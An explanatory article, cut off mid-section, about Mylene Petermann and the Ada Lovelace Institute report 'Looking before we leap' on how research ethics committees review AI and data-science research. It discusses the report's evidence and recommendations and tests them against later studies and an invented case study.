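# Mylene Petermann and the report "Looking before we leap" on ethics review of AI research

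## Who is Mylene Petermann, and what is on the public record?

Mylene Petermann is the first-listed author of *Looking before we leap*, a report on research ethics committees, which decide whether proposed studies at universities and companies may go ahead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published the report on 13 December 2022. Petermann and four co-authors examined how well the committees review research in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science, and concluded that most are not equipped to do this well. The acknowledgements list the Ada Lovelace Institute as Petermann's only affiliation and give no job title.

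Nearly everything on the public record about Petermann's professional life comes from that credit and from one panel discussion six weeks later. The acknowledgements list five names under "authored by", with Petermann's first (Petermann, Tempini, Kherroubi Garcia, Whitaker, Strait). The order is not alphabetical, so somebody presumably chose it, and in many fields the person who did the most work goes first. It is therefore reasonable to guess that Petermann was the lead author. However, policy institutes follow no common rule about author order, and the acknowledgements do not name a lead author or list who drafted which chapter.

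Petermann's name is also easy to miss. At the end of the PDF edition, the Ada Lovelace Institute asks readers to cite the report under the Institute's name alone, so citations that follow this request omit Petermann. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils and the project's public funder, credits three institutions and no individuals on its web page about the project, *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*. But the University of Exeter's repository lists *Looking before we leap* (2022) under all five authors, starting with Petermann and Tempini, in the same order as the report. A search for citations to "Petermann" would probably underestimate Petermann's influence.

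### The Institute, and what an ethics committee does

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. Its partners included the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society". Its staff write reports, run workshops and public consultations, and try to influence policy. In 2022 it said it had 24 staff in four teams, with backgrounds ranging from law and philosophy to software engineering, and that it also appointed outside consultants and advisers. We therefore can't tell from Petermann's listed affiliation whether Petermann was on staff or worked there on other terms.

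A research ethics committee (REC) is a body within an institution that reviews research proposals before the work starts and can require changes or refuse approval. In the United States it is usually called an institutional review board (IRB). A REC is meant to protect the people whom researchers study and to promote research that is ethical and of some value to society. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the first British committees began work informally in the National Health Service around 1966, and most university committees date from after 2000. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 required IRB approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. A 1991 regulation, the Common Rule, extended the requirement to federally funded human-subjects research in general, with some exceptions.

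At a typical university, a researcher fills in a form that describes the project and the risks they foresee. A checklist then determines who reviews the application. The full committee reviews projects such as a study of children or one in which the researcher sets up a fake account to observe an online community, while one or two members can approve a low-risk project. The members judge whether the applicant's account of the risks is sound, add any risks the applicant missed, and suggest ways to reduce them.

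Committee members are mostly colleagues from the same institution, and they are unpaid. American rules require at least five members, including one from outside the institution. In Britain, the Health Research Authority recommends 18 members and the Economic and Social Research Council at least seven. Big universities often have several levels of committees. Exeter has a central one and 11 more beneath it at college or discipline level. Many journals and conferences will not accept work that has failed a required review.

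### Three kinds of ethical risk

People use the phrase "research ethics" for several different worries, and much of the argument in *Looking before we leap* depends on keeping them apart. The Ada Lovelace Institute's five authors separate three:

- **Research process harms** are risks to the people studied that come from how researchers carry out the work, such as lost privacy or missing consent. The authors remark that people often, and confusingly, call this part alone "research ethics".
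- **Research integrity** is the honesty, transparency and reproducibility of the research. Did anyone make up data or hide a conflict of interest? Could somebody else repeat the result? Peer reviewers usually check this once the work is finished, and whistleblowers sometimes catch what they miss.
- **Broader societal impact** means the effects of the research, good or bad, on people and society beyond those studied, and on the environment. It includes misuse of the results by others.

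Research ethics committees traditionally concentrate on harms from the research process. They may look into an applicant's conflicts of interest, but they leave most questions of integrity to peer reviewers. They rarely consider societal impact, though "Looking before we leap" argues that they should.

One project can easily raise all three. The Ada Lovelace Institute's companion booklet, *Looking before we leap: Case studies* (2022), contains six invented applications for committee members to practise on. In one, fictional researchers want to collect several years of posts from Twitter, Reddit and health forums about sodium chlorite, an industrial chemical that some people swallow because they believe it cures malaria, cancer or COVID-19. They would use automated text analysis to find the most active "misinformants" and link the same person's activity across websites.

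The posters never agreed to take part, which raises the question of harm from the research process. The applicants reply that an open website is a kind of public space, so they don't need explicit consent. They promise to encrypt identities and paraphrase posts instead of quoting them. A committee might still worry, because linking a person's traces across several sites makes them easier to identify.

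The proposal also raises questions of integrity. One partner, a health forum, would supply data from its own platform and also advise on the method of analysis. Outsiders would not see the identifiable records, which would make the findings harder to check. On societal impact, the applicants assure the committee that their work will produce no tool that others could repurpose for surveillance. That assurance is hard to reconcile with their plan to track individuals across websites, even under an encrypted identifier. The booklet provides no model answers, and another reviewer could fairly weigh these points differently. But a committee that considered only consent and data storage would address only some of the proposal's problems.

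### Co-authors and funding

Several of Petermann's co-authors had first-hand experience of ethics review. Niccolò Tempini was a senior lecturer in data studies at Exeter and a member of the university's data science and AI institute, and had served on the Alan Turing Institute's ethics committee since spring 2019.

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia signed the report under the name of another organisation, Kairoi, but had worked at the Alan Turing Institute from October 2019 to December 2021, first in recruitment and then as an ethics research assistant. In an online CV, Kherroubi Garcia describes designing a new ethics committee process there with the institute's general counsel, and a new questionnaire for researchers.

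Kirstie Whitaker was also at the Alan Turing Institute, home of *The Turing Way*, an open handbook on data science. The template for the mock applications came from that handbook. Andrew Strait was an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, responsible for research partnerships, and was the contact for questions about the case studies.

This experience gives the report much of its practical detail. "Looking before we leap" presents the Alan Turing Institute's review process as an alternative to the usual one, and two of its authors had helped to run or design that process. Readers should know about their involvement, but it is no reason to dismiss the example.

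The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a public funding body under UK Research and Innovation, funded the project with a £100,000 grant. The Exeter repository also lists the Alan Turing Institute as a sponsor. The Ada Lovelace Institute had advised the council on AI ethics since 2019, and the council also funded two more of the institute's projects, one on recommendation systems with the BBC and one on AI and genomics with the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

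The work took longer than planned. The team held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions. Kherroubi Garcia, who helped design two workshops and led some of the group discussions, lists the publication under an earlier title, "Supporting AI Research Ethics Committees", and expected it in early 2022. UKRI later announced it for June 2022, but it came out that December. It is unknown when Petermann joined. They may have been involved from the start or joined after the workshops to help write up the results.

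### The panel of January 2023

Petermann's one documented public appearance was at an online discussion of the report, which the Ada Lovelace Institute held soon after publication. The event was scheduled for 5pm to 6pm on 24 January, according to the listing for *Looking before we leap?* (2023) by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups.

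The Ada Lovelace Institute's event page for *Looking before we leap?* lists six speakers. Three of them, Strait, Kherroubi Garcia and Petermann, co-wrote the report. The others were the computer scientist Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Dawn Bloxwich of the AI company DeepMind, and Quinn Waeiss of Stanford University. Bloxwich's name also appears in the report's acknowledgements, among the workshop participants and interviewees.

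The page lists "University of Bristol" under Petermann's name, whereas the report, six weeks earlier, had placed Petermann at the Ada Lovelace Institute. This suggests that Petermann had changed jobs but does not establish it. Reports often keep the affiliation an author had while doing the work, so any move could have come well before December. Petermann could also have held both connections at once. The page does not give a department or position at Bristol, or show whether Petermann was there as staff, as a student or in some other capacity. The University of Bristol advertised the discussion on its own website using the Institute's standard announcement, which does not mention Petermann.

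The organisers published five questions for the evening:

1. How well do committees at universities and private AI labs deal with the full range of risks?
2. Which risks come up most often?
3. How might committees need to change their structure and membership?
4. How can they assess effects on society further down the line?
5. What money or support would they need?

The most useful written account is a blog post by Helena Sewell for the law firm Burges Salmon. Sewell reports that Hall asked the panel whether anyone could have foreseen the ethical effects of the world wide web when it was first suggested. The panel then discussed when an ethics review should begin and end, and how different organisations could encourage more ethical research. The contact for the post is Tom Whittaker, in *AI Ethics*, who should not be confused with the co-author Kirstie Whitaker.

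At the close, the panellists suggested steps for the next six months, including talking more directly to the people who carry out AI research, adding statements about societal impact to research, sharing case studies, bringing a wider group of people into ethics reviews, and seeking independent advice. Sewell names no speaker except Hall and reports the suggestions as a group, so it is unclear which, if any, came from Petermann.

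The Institute posted a recording of the discussion on the event page, which may well include Petermann's remarks. No transcript has turned up, and neither the event page nor Sewell's post quotes Petermann. Times Higher Education quoted two other authors, Strait and Tempini, in its coverage of the report, and Tempini presented the report alone at a later seminar that the research centre Digit (2023) held on 26 April.

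### What is missing

Web searches for Petermann return no staff page at the Ada Lovelace Institute, no profile at the University of Bristol, no thesis, and no other report credit that clearly belongs to the same person. Petermann's education, job title at the Institute, dates of employment there, work at Bristol, and current workplace are undocumented.

Petermann has no staff page on the Ada Lovelace Institute's website. The institute keeps pages for some former staff, including a senior researcher who left in March 2023, but it may not keep one for everybody. Somebody who worked on a single project, or who left before the website changed, could easily have no page. The missing page is not evidence that Petermann's part in the report was small, and it doesn't show whether they stayed in the field afterwards.

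## Why did the report find ethics committees unprepared for AI research?

Petermann and the four co-authors based their findings on a review of the literature on ethics committees, the May 2021 workshops with 42 participants, and interviews with eight experts. Four British organisations presented their review procedures at the workshops.

In an appendix, "Looking before we leap" lists two limits of its research. Little independent research exists on ethics review inside companies, so the passages on that subject depend on companies' own statements, which the Ada Lovelace Institute could hardly verify. The report also covers only institutions in the UK, Europe and the USA.

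Evidence like this is good for learning what problems experienced people run into and how those problems arise, but it doesn't measure how common they are. When "several participants" complain that reviewers lack time, that could mean four people or 20. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on AI ethics are also probably more worried about the subject than the average committee member.

The literature and the workshops also overlap. "Looking before we leap" cites papers by Edward Dove and Brent Mittelstadt, who both took part in the workshops or interviews, and Dove was one of the report's three reviewers. This isn't improper in a small field, but agreement between the papers and the participants is weaker evidence than it would be if none of the participants had written the papers.

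### How an AI project can miss review

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public dataset of 70,000 faces from a photo-sharing website. The usual checklist covers risks such as deception, so this project would probably not go to the full committee. It may get an "expedited" review, which can cover as little as the plan for handling the data. After approving the project, the committee does not have to review it again.

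The face project might not even get an expedited review. Committees traditionally review research on human subjects, and this researcher never interacts with the people in the photographs. Many guidelines also exempt projects that reuse public or existing data. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute report, American federal rules make exceptions for public data, existing data and privately funded research. Some committees also skip review if the researcher will anonymise the data after collecting it, though matching anonymised data with a second dataset can sometimes identify the people in it.

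The exemption for public data is a problem because AI can extract information that nobody published. "Looking before we leap" gives the example of a Facebook system that looked for signs of suicidal intent in users' posts, which the company could pass to law enforcement for a welfare check. The users wrote the posts, but they had not disclosed a medical condition. There is still a sensible case for the exemption, since one more reader of public information seems to add little risk, and unpaid committees would be overwhelmed if they had to review every reuse of a public dataset.

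*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) gives a rough indication of how much AI research goes without ethics review. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to read every paper from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021–2022) and AAAI (2021–2023). About 9% of the papers collected new data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported an independent ethics review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI).

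Some researchers surely had approval and didn't mention it, and the language model may have misread some papers. Still, these papers come closest to traditional human-subjects research, so the researchers behind the other 91% had even less reason to approach a committee, although plenty of that work is theory that poses no obvious risk to anyone.

### Principles from medicine

The exemptions make more sense in light of where the rules came from. Committees work with principles that grew out of medical research, and the Ada Lovelace Institute report traces them through three main documents:

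- **The Nuremberg Code (1947).** Judges included it in their verdict on Nazi scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It requires voluntary consent from a competent person who understands the experiment. The subject can withdraw, and the researcher must stop if injury or death becomes likely.
- **The Declaration of Helsinki (1964).** The World Medical Association, which represents physicians, wrote it and has revised it several times. It lets researchers weigh the importance of a study against the risks to participants. The 1975 version gave independent committees the job of judging those risks.
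- **The Belmont Report (1979).** An American national commission wrote it after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed more than 600 Black men for 40 years to observe untreated syphilis. They deceived the men and did not give them the cure when one became available. The commission's principles are respect for persons (including informed consent), beneficence (a good balance of benefit over harm) and justice (a fair distribution of both).

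All three assume that researcher and subject deal with each other directly. A doctor who runs a trial knows the patients, can explain the risks to them, and can stop if somebody gets worse. The researcher with the 70,000 faces may not know who the people are, can't describe uses that nobody has thought of yet, and can't honour a withdrawal once other labs have copied the dataset. "Looking before we leap" therefore distinguishes human subjects from data subjects, people whose data a researcher uses, often without any contact.

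Workshop participants named consent and privacy among the hardest problems they faced. It is unclear, for example, whether researchers should ask for consent again every time they reuse data, or whether consent means much if people can't foresee what will happen to their data. But participants also worried that committees spend too much effort on consent and too little on wider ethical concerns. Even if people have properly consented to the use of their data, a committee may still need to consider whether the system should be built.

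This mismatch isn't unique to AI. Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, notes that social scientists have objected to rigid consent rules and committees without relevant expertise since the 1960s. Anthropologists, for example, dislike having open-ended fieldwork judged like a clinical trial. Part of the report's criticism is therefore an old complaint, with AI as a new and much larger example.

Others directly dispute the claim that traditional principles suit AI badly. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, describe a half-day workshop that the University of Oxford held in March 2024 for AI researchers, ethicists, lawyers and committee members. Attendees generally agreed that beneficence, justice and respect for autonomy remain central, and that existing committees provide a good basis for reviewing AI research. They reasoned that research participants need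 the same protection whatever tools a researcher uses.

That seems right for a patient in a trial of diagnostic software. It is less persuasive for people in a scraped dataset, who aren't participants in the usual sense, though perhaps the two groups differ less than they first seem to. Someone can think "respect for persons" is the right principle and still not know what it requires of a person who downloads 70,000 faces.

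### No settled principles for AI

Many ethical principles exist for AI, but most concern how to build and use AI systems, and few help a committee judge a research proposal. Terms such as fairness and transparency appear in many lists with different definitions. Workshop participants wanted to add other principles, including equality and environmental sustainability, and many reported confusion about whether the AI principles should supplement the medical ones.

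The Ada Lovelace Institute report also cites Mittelstadt's more basic objection that agreed principles might change very little in AI without institutions comparable to those in medicine. Medicine has shared aims, formal duties to patients, a long professional history and legal penalties for misconduct. AI developers, by contrast, come from many fields and often work for companies that want new products.

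Many committees fall back on data protection law, particularly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, because it gives them definite questions to ask about storage and access. But a project can store its data properly and still produce a tool for identifying members of a persecuted minority.

### Too little time and expertise

Workshop participants described committee service as a "thankless" job that people fit around their paid work. The few members with the right skills risk getting more applications than they can handle. Reviewing an AI proposal also requires two kinds of knowledge. To assess a system that predicts crime, for example, a committee needs to understand both the statistical method and policing.

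Some committees may not realise that they lack the expertise to review AI research. The Ada Lovelace Institute report cites research by Gabrielle Samuel and colleagues, who found committees that treated AI proposals mainly as a matter of data governance and thought this required no technical knowledge of AI.

Later studies support this part of the report best. In *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts*, Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 187 European research ethics experts between February and April 2024. When asked what hinders oversight of AI in health, 59% (73 people) chose a lack of scientific or technical understanding, and 44% (54 people) a lack of ethics expertise.

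Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics*, surveyed 261 committee members and ethics experts in Europe and also found that respondents saw a need for training. They mostly wanted to learn about broad technologies and their applications, and were less interested in specific techniques. This is mildly encouraging, because people without technical training can learn what facial recognition can do much more easily than how to audit its code.

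Suitable courses may be scarce. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, cite a 2017 review of 66 studies and 106 ethics courses, none of which offered targeted training on AI in healthcare. However, course providers have had years since then to add it.

The same problem appears outside the countries Petermann and co-authors studied. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), Haule, Mloka and Aboud interviewed 15 members and 10 administrative staff from 10 health research committees in Tanzania between October 2023 and June 2024. Ten of the 15 members had more than five years' experience, but only one was an information technologist. Administrators reported that their written procedures didn't cover AI and that most training dealt with conventional ethics and clinical trials. They often turned to outside experts,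 which added work for an already short-staffed office.

These four studies are not fully independent, because Lukaševičienė and colleagues read the Ada Lovelace Institute's report before writing their questionnaire, and the two European surveys share an author. People's accounts of their own competence are also fairly weak evidence. A stronger test would be to give the same AI proposal to 50 committees and count the risks each one missed. Even so, it would be surprising if members in both Europe and Tanzania reported a gap that didn't exist.

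### Projects with several committees

The Health Research Authority coordinates ethics review of clinical research in Britain, but committees that review AI research generally have no equivalent body to coordinate them. They can reach different conclusions about similar projects, even within one university. The Ada Lovelace Institute report cites a 2011 survey of research on American review boards, which found that some boards approved a project outright while others required major changes to a similar project or rejected it. The survey is good evidence that committees are inconsistent, but it is too old to show that AI made them more so.

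But AI could plausibly make these problems worse. Most medical guidelines recommend a separate review in every place where a study runs, which works well if each hospital has its own patients. A scraped dataset may contain data about people from a hundred countries, and the researchers may not know which ones. Several committees could then spend months on the same proposal without any of them knowing the people affected.

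Partnerships with companies raise further questions about who profits, who owns the findings and who gets the data. "Looking before we leap" mentions a plan by England's National Health Service to gather patients' records in a central database for researchers and commercial partners. Critics objected that the service had failed to alert patients, millions of people opted out, and the government postponed the plan. The case is a warning about public trust, but the report doesn't show that an ethics committee made a mistake in it.

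### Harm that appears after approval

Some harms become visible only once researchers have collected the data or trained the model. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for instance, found that popular facial recognition systems performed much worse on people with darker skin and on people who weren't men, because the training data contained too few of them. A committee could ask in advance whose faces are in a dataset, but most committees' remit doesn't cover whether somebody will later use the finished system to discriminate.

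Committees also overlook some harms that occur during the research itself. They rarely consider the electricity that a large model consumes, or the pay and wellbeing of the workers who label training data online. McKee explains that researchers still disagree about whether these workers count as research participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional society for language technology, lists them separately from human subjects.

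The most striking evidence in the Ada Lovelace Institute report is a list of disputed research that, according to the authors, institutions had approved. It includes physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from a face, and phrenology, which did the same with the shape of the skull. But "approved" could mean that a full committee studied the proposal, that one member glanced at it, or that somebody decided it needed no review. The report gives these details:

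| Disputed research | What the report states about its ethics review |
|---|---|
| Detecting sexual orientation from photographs | Passed, because scraped images did not count as human-subjects research |
| Recognising Uighurs, a Muslim minority in China, by their faces | Passed for the same reason |
| Detecting "criminality"; physiognomy; phrenology | Passed institutional review; no committee or type of review named |
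| Microsoft chatbot able to spread disinformation | Approved by a corporate lab; no procedure described |
| Google paper linked to surveillance of Uighurs | Approved by a corporate lab; no procedure described |

The explanation for the first two cases is a little confusing. "Looking before we leap" says that committees reviewed these projects without considering the effects on society, but also that the projects passed because they weren't human-subjects research. If the second statement is right, the decisions were closer to exemptions than endorsements. That would strengthen the complaint about public data, but it wouldn't show that committees examined the risks and misjudged them. The report doesn't give enough detail about the remaining cases to tell what went wrong, or whether a committee outside the companies ever saw the Microsoft and Google work.

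Some projects are checked after approval. Lukaševičienė and colleagues surveyed experts, and over 70% (53 people) named a single review before the start as the main model for AI in health, while about 20% reported an initial review followed by some monitoring. This monitoring often means little more than approving changes to the plan, because European committees usually lack the legal powers and staff to do more. One Tanzanian administrator told Haule and colleagues that monitoring approved AI research was "nearly impossible with current resources".

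### Secrecy in company committees

Company committees did better than university committees in some ways. Members told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they had more money and staff, and that they often considered effects on society as well as on research subjects. One company's committee returned to projects during data collection and after publication. Another reported consulting more than 25 experts on a single biomedical project.

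Outsiders can't easily check how companies review the ethics of their AI research. "Looking before we leap" found no corporate AI lab that had published its policies and criteria for ethical review, and none of the company committees its authors spoke to had a lay member or outside expert on its board. Companies often ask outside advisers to sign confidentiality agreements, which can last forever and carry heavy penalties, so a small charity might reasonably refuse to sign one.

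Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a company is protecting the public or itself. In 2020, Google began to send papers on sensitive topics, such as facial analysis, to its legal, policy and public relations teams. In at least three reported cases, reviewers told researchers to adopt a more positive tone and remove references to Google products. "Looking before we leap" cites research in which academic committees also made decisions to spare their institution embarrassment, but their procedures are usually easier to find out about.

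### Do reviewers think they are unprepared?

When Lukaševičienė and colleagues asked whether current oversight of AI research in health was sufficient, more respondents said it was (41%, or 31 people) than said it wasn't (25%, or 19 people). The rest were in between. Still, AI worried respondents more than some other technologies did. For example, 69% considered oversight sufficient for biobanks, which store human tissue and other samples for research.

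It seems odd that 59% complained of poor technical understanding but only 25% called oversight insufficient. The gap may be partly because fewer people answered the question about sufficiency. Some may also trust outside advisers to fill in what they don't know, or have no way of noticing what their committee misses.

Some participants at Oxford told Kerasidou and colleagues they feared that committees might make the opposite mistake, treating every proposal that mentions AI as high-risk and delaying harmless work, such as a project that uses a model to turn research findings into art. This could easily happen alongside the failures that Petermann and the co-authors describe. An overcautious committee might spend weeks reviewing the art project but never be asked to review the use of the 70,000 faces.

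Most of these newer findings also come from health research, where committees have the longest experience and the clearest rules. If reviewers there feel only moderately well prepared, reviewers in computer science departments are unlikely to be better prepared.

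## What did the authors propose, and would it work?

Petermann and the four co-authors made eight recommendations, grouped by who would have to act:

| Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Ethics committees | 1. Ask researchers for a statement of their project's effects on society |
| | 2. Review high-risk projects at several stages |
| | 3. Recruit members from more disciplines, and people whom the research may affect |
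| Universities and companies | 4. Set up hubs for training and shared knowledge |
| | 5. Company labs: publish how they review research, and consult outsiders |
| Funders, conferences, journals and policymakers | 6. Write international principles for AI research, a "Belmont 2.0" |
| | 7. Reward researchers who think about ethics |
| | 8. Increase funding for ethics review |

Impact statements and multi-stage review would change a committee's work the most. The other proposals largely supply the people, guidance and money those two would need.

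### Societal impact statements

The first recommendation is that researchers describe the good and bad effects they expect a project to have on society, including possible misuse. Institutions would train researchers to do this, and could require the training for funding or ethics approval.

The Ada Lovelace Institute report describes a major disagreement at the workshops over whether a committee could reject a project because of its statement. Some participants thought institutions should not rule research out over harms that hadn't happened, and feared that researchers would come to see committees as police. They wanted committees to require a statement without judging its content. Others replied that a few statements would reveal risks too great to ignore.

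Petermann and the co-authors don't say which of two policies they propose, which is a serious gap. The softer policy would let a researcher write "no foreseeable harm" and carry on, while the stricter one could let a few unpaid colleagues block a project because of a guess about what strangers might do with it. The worry about a chilling effect on research applies mostly to the stricter policy, and the softer one is the closest the authors come to answering it.

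Misuse is also hard to foresee, especially for theoretical work. One participant gave the example of a slightly more efficient way to train an image detection model. The authors accept that a committee may fail to imagine some risks, and hope that better guidance, a wider membership and later reviews will catch more of them.

### What happened at NeurIPS

In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include an impact statement, and a special group of reviewers assessed the statements. Some researchers objected that they would become a box-ticking exercise or discourage certain kinds of research. A year later, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with questions in a submission checklist.

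NeurIPS no longer requires a section on broader impacts, though its guidance for authors, NeurIPS (2025), says they should still consider possible harm to society. Its guidelines for reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026), say that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically no reason to reject a paper, and that authors deserve credit for being open about negative effects. This is sensible, since few people will admit to a risk if their paper would be rejected for it, but it also means that a careless answer has little consequence for them.

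In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers change their work when a reviewer objects to it on ethical grounds. They studied another large AI conference, ICLR, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. They found 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and traced 446 of them to a later public version. The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 cases, and had mainly changed how they discussed it in another 153. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifying details or getting consent.

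These figures probably understate somewhat how well ethics flags work. The sample leaves out accepted papers, as well as projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and some flags were surely mistaken. Still, the low rate of change makes sense, because researchers have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments by the time they submit a paper to a conference. Nishi and colleagues therefore want conferences to review ethics before researchers submit the full paper. The low rate of change is also a reason to ask for impact statements in an ethics application, when researchers can still change their plans.

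### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University built a scheme to review projects at that earlier moment. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran. Applicants to one of the university's AI funding programmes must write a statement about their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also set out principles for reducing those risks and show how the research design follows them.

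The programme first chooses proposals on merit. At least two academics then read each chosen proposal, one from roughly the same field and one with a different perspective. They score their level of concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but the applicants see only the comments. The whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals. The programme releases no money until the process is over, but it keeps the final decision on funding.

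The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Of the 23 seed-grant leaders who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It depends on researchers' own impressions, nobody measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because of the ethics review. The panel approved every proposal, which suggests that it did not block research, but that leaves out people who decided not to apply.

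The individual cases are more informative. One team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether software designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them on diverse groups.

Another team planned to detect stress at work. The researchers had already noticed that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, and after some discussion they promised to explain its privacy protections in all their papers. That might influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from misusing it.

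Early applicants at Stanford tended to name a risk on the form and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's form covers expected effects, limitations and possible misuse, and would be better if it also required such a plan.

Stanford created a new panel alongside its IRB, whereas Petermann and the co-authors want existing committees to review societal impact. Kherroubi Garcia defended this approach in a 2023 summary of the report, writing that there was "no need to reinvent the wheel". Stanford's results support reviewing societal impact, but they don't show that an ordinary ethics committee could do it.

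### The limit in American law

American committees have another reason to leave this work to a separate panel. Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

*AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, a blog post from the American research ethics association PRIM&R, cites the study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs as an example of the problem. Critics feared that repressive governments would use the technology. Because of the clause, an IRB probably couldn't have refused approval for that reason, even if the study had counted as human-subjects research.

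The stricter version of the first recommendation conflicts with the Common Rule. An IRB could perhaps still collect impact statements without weighing them. A university can also have another body weigh them, because the rule lets university officials reject research that an IRB has approved. But British committees aren't bound by the rule, and much AI research in the United States falls outside it.

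The clause is also narrower than it looks. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research protections, examined it in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) and concluded that IRBs should consider direct harm to people outside a study if the risk is more than minimal. In its example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders, an IRB should consider whether the results would stigmatise such families, but not whether politicians might later send the boys to boot camps.

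SACHRP acknowledged the common complaint that IRBs take on more and more duties and neglect their main one ("mission creep"), but didn't think it justified ignoring these risks. Its advice still leaves a large gap for AI, because research on data that don't identify individuals usually needs no IRB review, even if the findings could harm a whole group. The committee left that problem to funders, institutions, researchers and journal editors.

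### Review at several stages

For the second recommendation, the Ada Lovelace Institute report sketches four stages:

1. **Design.** Researchers assess the likely effects on society, and the institution decides how much review the project needs.
2. **Development.** The committee carries out its usual review and names a contact whom researchers can tell about changes of plan.
3. **Before publication.** Researchers return to the earlier concerns in light of their results, and get advice on whether to release data or code.
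4. **Two or three years later.** The committee takes some past projects and checks who used the work and whether the expected harms or benefits appeared.

Petermann and the co-authors concede that their plan could multiply the time unpaid members spend on reviews. They argue that institutions should pay members more and reserve the full process for high-risk projects. They also cite a warning from Ferretti and colleagues that overlapping committees could duplicate each other's work.

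Limiting the process to high-risk projects means that a project judged low-risk at the start gets no later reviews, even though those reviews are supposed to catch risks that nobody foresaw. The authors' idea of "milestones" helps a little, since an event such as a new research partner could trigger another review. A committee could also review a few supposedly low-risk projects chosen at random.

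American rules again favor the opposite approach. Under the HHS text, an IRB normally doesn't have to keep reviewing a study once only data analysis remains, though it may choose to. That is reasonable for a drug trial whose patients have finished treatment, but AI researchers may build the model during the analysis.

The ICLR results suggest that a review just before publication may not change much, since researchers may only reword the paper. But a committee has more power over researchers than a conference does, because they can take a rejected paper elsewhere more easily than they can change employers. Some important choices, such as whether to release the code, are also still open just before publication.

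### Trying the proposals on one application

The Ada Lovelace Institute's companion booklet contains six invented applications. One is the project described earlier on people who promote sodium chlorite online as a cure. The others concern synthetic data about iodide in seawater, brain-inspired neural networks, software that maps gangs by their tattoos, emotion recognition intended to help autistic people, and an app that records volunteers' online activity to audit social media algorithms. The booklet offers discussion prompts instead of answers, so the assessment below is the writer's own.

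A conventional review would begin with consent and privacy. The applicants point out that users can delete posts they don't want to be public, but deleting a post from a forum won't delete the researchers' copy. Would the team delete that too? Encrypting names may not protect people either, because a researcher who can read a post can probably find its author by pasting a sentence into a search engine.

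The committee should also ask whether users of the partner forum, MammaMiaHealth, knew about the preliminary analysis it has already done, and whether the forum will receive the linked records. If the answers are good and there is a date for deleting the data, many committees would probably approve the project.

**An impact statement** would raise different questions. The benefits could be large, because people have died from taking sodium chlorite. But software that finds people who persistently post about it could presumably be adapted to find persistent critics of a government. The applicants' promise not to create such a tool is doubtful, because automatically identifying "misinformants" requires some way to tell them from everyone else.

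The method could also lead researchers to accuse the wrong people. A cancer patient who sincerely believes in the cure and posts about it every day might look like a seller. The booklet's prompts mention that language software may be biased against people who don't speak English, which matters because the applicants are particularly worried about sub-Saharan Africa. Another prompt warns of "vigilante science", in which researchers act as both judge and jury.

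If the committee also required a plan for reducing these risks, as Stanford does, the applicants would have to defend linking accounts, the most intrusive part of their design. They mostly want to know how claims and evidence spread, and they could learn much of that by following links and phrases between websites, without following individuals. If they do need to link accounts, they should explain why, and maybe link only accounts that sell the product.

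**A second review before publication** could use facts that weren't available at the start, such as how many people the software labelled as misinformants and how often manual checks showed the label was wrong. The applicants promise to publish only aggregate results, but if the study finds that just a dozen accounts connect the main forums, regular users might recognise them in a network diagram.

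A journal may also want the data and code so that others can check the findings. The committee could advise the team to publish its results but keep the account-linking code private, and let approved researchers test it on a secure system. But this would make the study harder to reproduce.

In this example, the impact statement seems more valuable than the second review, because most of the possible misuse is foreseeable from the application. The second review would mainly be for checking whether anyone is identifiable in the results and deciding what to release. It would be more useful for a project whose methods are still vague, such as the booklet's social media app, whose fictional researchers haven't decided how to analyse their data.

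### A wider membership

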